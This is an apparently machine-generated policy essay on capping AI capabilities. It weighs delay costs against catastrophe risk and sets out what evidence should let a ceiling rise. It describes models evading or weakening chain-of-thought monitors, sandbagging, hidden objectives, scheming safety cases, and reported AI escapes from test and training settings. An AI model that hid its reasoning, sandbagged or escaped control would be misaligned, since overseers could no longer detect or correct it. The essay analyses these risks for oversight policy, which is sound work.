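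Uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous weakens the comparison most. Negotiators could calculate the margin in Iran's limits, but nobody can calculate one for AI. Limits on battleships and nuclear tests didn't need such a calculation, because almost any number that both sides respected would have slowed an arms race. But if an inability ceiling is slightly too high, developers can build a model that can do serious harm, even if every government complies. Asilomar's scientists faced similar uncertainty, but they could reduce it with small, contained experiments.

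AI's mix of civilian and military uses weakens the comparison much less, because most of these technologies had both kinds of use. The superpowers applied the same limit to civilian nuclear explosions as to weapons tests. Civilian uranium fuel needs far less enrichment than a bomb, so a single limit could allow one and forbid the other. AI has no such gap in cybersecurity, so a regulator would have to forbid some legitimate uses, and the history of computer exports suggests that businesses would press hard to get them back.

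An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that none of the other measurements had. A uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present. Inspectors can count chips about as reliably as they once counted centrifuges, if they can find the chips, but they can't yet be as confident that a model with a low score on a test of dangerous abilities lacks those abilities.

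## What would a ceiling cost?

While a ceiling was in force, people would miss out on whatever good more capable models would have done. They could keep using every model below the ceiling, and developers could make those models cheaper and better at particular jobs. But a ceiling that required developers to show their models lack dangerous cyberattack abilities would now ban some existing models, so people would also lose tools they already use.

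Most of the cost is delay. Suppose a stronger model would discover a drug worth $10 billion a year to patients, and a ceiling postpones the discovery by three years. The ceiling costs $30 billion, however long people go on using the drug, but patients who die during the delay never get it.

Developers could recover some of the loss by improving models in narrow fields. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but that automating AI and alignment research seems more urgent. A ceiling would give companies more reason to work on neglected fields like mathematics.

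How much they could recover depends on what the ceiling limits. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 crossed "an invisible capability line" in November 2025, when a small improvement put much harder programming problems within reach. GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4's, so a limit on pretraining alone might have allowed that jump, while a limit on what finished models can do might have prevented it. If Willison is right, a ceiling that prevents only a small improvement could still keep much harder problems out of reach.

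### How much would stronger models add?

The best evidence that waiting a few years would sacrifice little is that people adopt AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and added less than one percentage point to labour productivity. People presumably use it more now.

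Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

If businesses haven't yet made full use of the models they have, they could still gain a lot under a ceiling. But slow adoption also pushes much of the cost into later years. Suppose the benefit of stronger models would rise steadily from nothing to 5% of world output over ten years, then stay there. Delaying the whole rise by three years would cost 15% of one year's output in total, but only about two of those 15 percentage points would be lost while the ceiling was in force. The loss would be smaller if businesses used the time to reorganise around AI and then adopted the stronger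 models faster.

Some recent achievements clearly depended on the newest models. OpenAI began solving open mathematics problems once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A ceiling set just before that upgrade would have delayed those results.

In Anthropic's biology exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2 saved teams much more time than Opus 5.5 did. Anthropic uses the same exercise to look for weapons risks, so here the benefit and the danger increase together.

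The evidence for medicine is weaker. In a statement, OpenAI says AI is helping to find treatments for diseases, but it gives no example and doesn't say whether the work needed the latest models.

### The break-even point

A ceiling is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *L* > *b* × *T*

Here Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause, *b* is the benefit forgone each year and *T* is the delay in years.

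If the ceiling forgoes 1% of annual world output for three years, it costs 3% of one year's output. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of ten years' output, the ceiling breaks even by making one 0.3 percentage points less likely. With the slow-adoption figures above, the ceiling costs 15% of a year's output and must lower the risk by 1.5 points to break even. Discounting matters less. If the catastrophe would come ten years from now and the government discounts future losses by 3% a year, the required reduction rises from 0.3 points to about 0.4.

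Whether a ceiling could achieve this depends on how large the risk is without one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, the ceiling in the first example would have to remove only 6% of it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject that ceiling, because its cost would exceed its benefit even if it removed all of the risk.

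The ceiling also has to remove risk, not just postpone it. If researchers learned nothing useful in three years, Δ*p* would be close to zero. It could even be negative if a less careful rival took the lead or capability jumped when the limit was lifted.

### Counting lives

Ten years' output is a reasonable figure for a disaster that wrecks the economy, but far too low for one that kills everyone. Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed everyone would count as a loss of about 118 years' output, and the break-even point in the first example would fall from 0.3 points to about 0.025.

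Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he says in an article by his business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). These estimates support a ceiling only if it buys about as much safety for the money as other measures.

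AI might also save lives. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. He asks how large that chance can be before society should refuse. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

*u* = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

Here *u* is a person's wellbeing, *c* is consumption (with today's US average as 1) and *ū* is a constant. With γ = 2, Jones's figures give *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. An average American today has a wellbeing of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. People who value consumption this way have much more to lose from extinction than they could gain from growth.

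| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate makes such a difference because it doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

These figures are for a choice between using AI now and never using it, but a ceiling only makes people wait. Suppose γ is 2, the risk is 5% today and society can wait three years. On Jones's other assumptions, waiting is better if it reduces the risk to about 4.7%, or to 3.3% if AI would also halve the death rate. Jones says it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and in results from corrected code released in August 2025, pausing is sometimes optimal.

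### The people who die while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about lives further. About 170,000 people die every day, or 186 million in three years. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery.

Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

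(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This again compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year in his model, so when the risk from AI is around 20%, waiting pays only while it falls by about two percentage points a year. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the result for a 3% discount rate in brackets where it differs:

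| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of what remains | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait (29 years) |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) |
| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

A three-year delay is about right for someone who thinks the risk is 20% and will halve every year, but much too long for someone who starts at 5%. Discounting favours waiting here because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than it shrinks the harm of dying soon.

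Bostrom's practical advice conflicts with an inability ceiling. He would move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn the most from the real system. An inability ceiling would stop developers before they built that system. But his plan works only if developers can contain the system while they study it, and the escapes at OpenAI in July and September 2026 give good reason to doubt they can.

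He also warns that a pause could cause a recession, push AI work into the military, or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, expected people to quote it as a general case for speed. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered.

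### Future generations

A short delay looks like a very small loss if we count future people. If civilisation could last another 10,000 years, a three-year delay is 0.03% of that time, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points would justify it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely.

Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risks that build up without it. If those other risks had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a three-year wait would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

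When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk can fall or rise. With γ = 2 and AI that produces unlimited wealth, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. These figures again compare using AI with never using it. Later generations would lose almost nothing if they could still have the longer lives after a three-year wait.

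### Would a ceiling weaken defenders?

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. Defenders would need powerful, aligned AI to secure those systems, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections, including against engineered diseases.

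He also says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead whatever the consequences is absurd. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

How much a ceiling would hurt defenders depends on where it is set. Pachocki says there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models. A freeze at today's level would let defenders keep using those models, but a rollback would take them away, while attackers might keep stolen or downloaded copies.

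*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that defenders probably have the advantage in cybersecurity, but points out that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install updates and configure systems properly. A smarter model won't help these places much if nobody installs the fixes.

The essay's example of nearly bug-free software is TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. A freeze on AI capabilities might help defenders in a similar way. They could search important software with the best permitted model until it found nothing new, and attackers limited to similar models would then struggle to find a way in. Without a freeze, each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed.

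The argument for stronger defensive AI is much better if attackers ignore the ceiling, because defenders might then face models more capable than their own. It is also better when the threat is disease, because existing models may not be able to invent the protection people need.

### Resilience instead of limits

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather help society withstand and recover from whatever AI does. They also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about the risks. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI. They think AI's harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. If they are right, a drastic limit meant to stop superintelligence would do more harm than good.

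This is a good argument for strengthening defences with or without a ceiling. Governments can help hospitals update their computers without knowing which forecast is right. The argument is also a good reason not to make a ceiling permanent on the basis of a speculative probability.

The argument is weaker as a reason to have no ceiling. Slow adoption by hospitals is weak evidence about attackers, who don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate a tool that often fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that makes it harder to assume people will stay in control. And a temporary ceiling could provide the time needed to build resilience.

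Resilience may well cost less than a ceiling as a defence against ordinary cyberattacks, but it is no substitute for one against extinction, which would leave nobody to recover. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely extinction is.

### Who would pay?

The most serious harm would be to patients, because a ceiling would delay new treatments. But new treatments need long clinical trials, as Bostrom points out, so many people who died during a three-year ceiling would have died before a new drug reached them anyway. Much of the harm would come later, to people who died during the three years by which a treatment was delayed. Regulators could reduce this harm by exempting narrow medical models, as MIRI's draft treaty might.

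Bostrom says people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and some might not live long enough to benefit from a later arrival. In Jones's model with γ = 2, an average American would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept 0.8%. So if wealthy countries set a ceiling according to their own citizens' tolerance for risk, it may be stricter than poorer people would choose.

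Poorer countries might lose less than this suggests, because many could still gain a great deal from existing models, which would keep getting cheaper. They may also have less money to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. But if only the United States and China set the ceiling, other countries would share the losses without having had a say in the decision.

Developers below the frontier would lose little until they reached the ceiling, and in the meantime the leaders couldn't extend their lead. Investors in the leading companies would bear much of the financial loss, because they invested expecting profits from models that the ceiling would delay. The companies could recover some of that loss by using their chips to run existing models for more customers.

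The voluntary pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to the size of these losses. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned run, but it continued smaller-scale training. It lost ground by pausing in September because its competitors could carry on. A ceiling that applied to all of them would remove much of that disadvantage, but customers would wait longer for better models from any company.

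## What evidence should allow the ceiling to rise?

How much a ceiling costs depends heavily on how long it lasts, and that depends on what developers must show before it rises.

### The conditions proposed so far

In OpenAI's essay on perplexity, Jakub Pachocki wants developers to stay below a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone". His one example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Reuters noted that he didn't specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Nobody can test the condition as written. A developer could build a new monitor, call it the successor and move past the limit, even if the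 monitor worked no better than the old one.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are a little more specific in OpenAI's statement of 30 November. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people or other systems can detect what a model is doing and why. This is easier to test because OpenAI already measures it. But they don't say what score would be enough, and they expect that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

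The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Pollsters can measure public support, though the result will depend on how they word the question. Consensus is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. If the rule required 90% agreement, and 15% of researchers believed that nobody could ever control superintelligence, no evidence about a particular system would satisfy it. Because the statement is about superintelligence, its conditions suit the last increases in the ceiling better than the early ones.

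The remaining option is to require a new kind of safety case. A developer that can no longer show its model is too weak to do serious harm would have to show that the model can be trusted not to.

### What a trustworthiness case would have to show

Clymer and colleagues divide the argument into two claims. The developer must show that the model behaved as intended, for example by always following the developer's rules, wherever the tests were reliable, and that it will keep doing so for as long as it is in use.

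The claim about future behaviour is the harder one. Users will try many things that testers didn't, and a model might misbehave only in response to very rare inputs. Suppose one input in ten million causes a disastrous action. A developer that tests 100,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of finding such an input, but a model that handles 100 million requests a day would receive about ten.

The model might also be scheming, behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. A developer could try to prove that it isn't scheming, or to read from its internal activity whether it represents an action as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think either approach will probably need fundamental research advances.

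In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketch how a developer might argue that a model's hidden aims won't lead to catastrophe. The three main arguments are that the model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. The paper uses evidence that the model is aligned only to support these arguments.

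*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies much more on alignment. In debate, two copies of a model argue over whether an answer is right and a judge rewards the winner, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy.
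2. In such an equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the model is in use.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Nobody can directly observe whether training has reached an equilibrium, so the developer would have to infer it. The last claim limits the model to uses that can tolerate some errors. A model that makes 10,000 research decisions a month with an error rate of 0.1% will get about ten wrong. That may be acceptable if sabotaging a project would take 50 wrong decisions, but not if a single one could disable the monitoring.

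Safety engineers would want more than good test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares AI to aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. On this view, a developer should also justify how it trained the model, including why it chose any design that performs better but reasons less openly. Otherwise the safety case risks becoming "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made.

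### What auditors can find

Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is a good reason to give a regulator's auditors full access.

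But in the UK institute's contest on sandbagging, auditors who could examine the models' internals still classified only one model in five correctly. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can give auditors useful leads, but it isn't yet reliable enough for them to certify that a model has no hidden aims.

Developers also look for misbehaviour in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

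AI systems already do some safety work. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find malicious instructions that fool its models, then trains the models to resist them. The share of such attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the success rate fell about 18-fold. At the new rate, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

This kind of research is fairly easy to automate because a computer can check whether an attack worked. It is harder for a computer to check whether a model has a hidden aim, so people would need some reason to trust an AI system before it did that research.

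### Newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI tests monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first model did, such as whether a planted hint changed the first model's answer. In the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, the score is the share of cases where the behavior occurred that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases where it didn't that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor guessing at random would score 0.25. Scores tend to be higher when models write out more of their reasoning.

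OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that a model's written reasoning might be honest because reinforcement learning teaches the model that it won't be punished for anything it thinks there.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the models' reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes wrote none. Monitors that saw everything the models produced also generally did worse on Astra. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but in one test this was because Astra was clumsier at hiding a violation.

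OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

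GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's measure. In an earlier study, OpenAI had concluded that models' control over their written reasoning probably wasn't yet a major risk to monitoring. That may have been right for the models it tested, but a regulator would have been wrong to rely on it for later models.

The UK institute cautions that some of the maths problems may have been in Astra's training data. The institute also had little time, couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

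OpenAI did test that, by telling Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. It caught far fewer when the prompt said that a monitor was reading the reasoning, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Some of those attacks came with no written reasoning, but a monitor that read the whole record still caught every one.

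Astra also failed to hide long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to solve difficult maths problems secretly while doing other work, and a monitor with access to the whole record always detected it. So monitoring still works fairly well against plans that a model has to work out in writing. It may work less well as models become able to do more without writing their reasoning down. If the 30.9 minutes in the table grew by the same factor again, it would exceed four hours.

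Astra's design may add to the problem because its "looped" transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning in numbers instead of words. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

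### One hypothetical rise

Suppose a ceiling meant to prevent fully automated AI research is set at a log-perplexity of 0.76, and a developer wants permission to go past it. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has agreed on any.

Each rise in the ceiling should be smaller than the gap between two generations of models, because Sol and Astra differ so much in the properties that monitoring depends on. The agency might allow three times as much effective compute. If the unavoidable error is 0.50 and each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the remaining error, a threefold increase would lower the log-perplexity to about 0.73. The agency would test unfinished versions of the model and could stop the run early.

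Before the developer applies, the agency should publish the results it requires. For monitoring, it should set separate minimums for catching misbehaviour and clearing innocent work, because a dangerous monitor and a merely annoying one can get the same score on OpenAI's combined measure. A monitor that misses 30% of sabotage but clears all honest work scores 0.70, and so does one that catches all sabotage but flags 30% of honest work.

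The agency might require the monitor to catch 99% of sabotage attempts and correctly clear 99% of harmless tasks. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of sabotage attempts, the monitor would have to catch about 300 test attempts in a row, all as inventive as the model's own. It must also raise few enough false alarms for staff to check. If the model did a million tasks a month, false alarms on 1% of them would give staff 10,000 cases to check.

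The agency should test the auditors too. It could give them ten models, some with hidden goals planted by another team, and require them to classify at least nine correctly before it trusts their verdict on the new model. Today's auditors would probably fail, judging by the results of the UK contest.

Independent reviewers would then need the model, its internals, its training records and enough time. The UK institute's unfinished tests of Astra suggest that a test reviewers can't complete should count as a failure. Reviewers could also write a risk case, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that Britain's defence ministry has considered and rejected risk cases. The agency could get much of the same benefit by paying a rival team to defeat the developer's monitors.

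If the reviewers approved, the developer could start a 90-day trial in which a small group of its staff would use the model on isolated computers, but not to build its successor. A trial can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, as one did with OpenAI's model for long tasks.

A trial without serious failures proves much less. If the model completed 100,000 tasks without one, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Ten million tasks a month could then produce up to 300 serious failures. The agency should therefore let use grow in stages and keep checking for failures.

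Permission should expire after a fixed time, perhaps a year, unless the developer renews its case. Clymer and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that other industries must renew their certificates. The agency should also withdraw permission early if the monitor falls below its minimum, if the model escapes or someone steals it, or if a new technique reveals abilities well above the forecast. Users would then go back to the previous model. Until the agency confirms the rise, the developer shouldn't publish the model's parameters or train other models on its outputs, because it can't undo either.

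OpenAI's pauses are the closest thing to a precedent. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August 2026, after setting higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. It paused again after the September escape, which may have been unrelated to the restarted run. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and also judged whether it had met them, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether the restart was premature.

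### Conditions that are too vague or too strict

A vague condition makes it more likely that the ceiling will rise too early, especially when the developer interprets the condition. OpenAI promises to slow or stop systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", and adds in its report on Astra that it will accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It hasn't published the limit. Monitoring had already become harder with Astra, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it did better on alignment tests. That may well have been the right decision, but a company that can substitute one kind of evidence for another after seeing the results will usually find a kind that its model passes.

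If the condition for raising the ceiling were impossible to meet, the ceiling would be permanent without anyone having to argue for a permanent ban. Requiring proof that debate training had reached an equilibrium might have this effect, and so might requiring near-unanimity among scientists. Developers would then have less reason to pay for safety research, since no result could help them raise the ceiling, and governments would have less reason to stay in the agreement.

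The agency could check whether its conditions for raising the ceiling are too strict or too loose by trying them on models it already understands. A condition is too strict if an old, harmless model fails it, and too loose if a model that another team has deliberately sabotaged passes. The agency should also have to explain in writing, perhaps once a year, what evidence is still missing and whether anyone could realistically produce it. The ceiling should stay in place during that review, because a fixed expiry date would reward developers for waiting.

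### Overhang

A ceiling that lasts for years can create an overhang, a stock of unused chips, data and methods that would allow a sudden jump once the limit is lifted. Suppose that in each year of a three-year ceiling, algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys chips that are 1.3 times as fast. By the end, the same budget would buy about 59 times as much effective compute. If the government then abolished the ceiling, developers could use all of that increase in one training run, and what they had learned about monitoring the old models might not apply to the new one.

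Supporters of a ceiling reply that it should rise in small steps. Threefold steps would split a 59-fold jump into four, with tests after each. This is a good answer as long as the ceiling stays in force, but at two steps a year, the four steps would take two years. Algorithms and chips would keep improving in the meantime, so at the same rates, developers would need almost five years to catch up with what was technically possible, and they would push hard for larger steps.

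Small steps don't help if the ceiling collapses, as Iran's enrichment limits did after the United States withdrew from the agreement. Companies could then use the whole overhang at once. Governments could reduce that danger by limiting how many chips companies accumulate, or by restricting research into better algorithms, though that would be intrusive and hard to enforce. A ceiling might also shrink the overhang, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. They would still buy many to run existing models, and could later use those chips for training.

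### Does safety research need stronger models?

One objection to a long-lasting ceiling is that researchers can't learn to control systems that don't exist yet. Astra is good evidence for this, because researchers who had studied only GPT-5.5 would have seen a model with almost no control over its written reasoning, and might reasonably have relied on that limitation. If research on weak models doesn't carry over to strong ones, a ceiling might delay the danger without making anyone better prepared.

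But researchers can still learn a lot from the models they already have. They can't reliably detect sandbagging in models built to do it, and they don't know how often Astra's apparent good behaviour depends on recognising a test. They can also study evasion in today's models by asking for it, as OpenAI did. The company evidently thought it could learn something about its next model from weaker ones. When it held back its largest run in August, it said that smaller-scale training and evaluations would help it check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

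To test how far this works, a regulator could require developers to use their existing models to forecast, before each step, how well monitors would work on the next model. If several forecasts in a row were accurate, the regulator could allow larger steps. If they were badly wrong, as a forecast based on GPT-5.5 would probably have been for Astra, developers would have to do more research on weaker models before the ceiling could rise again.

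Some researchers would prefer an exemption to build and study one stronger model in strict isolation. This would answer the objection most directly, but the July and September escapes both began in settings meant for testing or training. Researchers also don't need the exemption yet, because the best existing models are already stronger than anyone knows how to monitor reliably. The exemption would make more sense once researchers could pass the tests for those models and were running out of things to learn from them.
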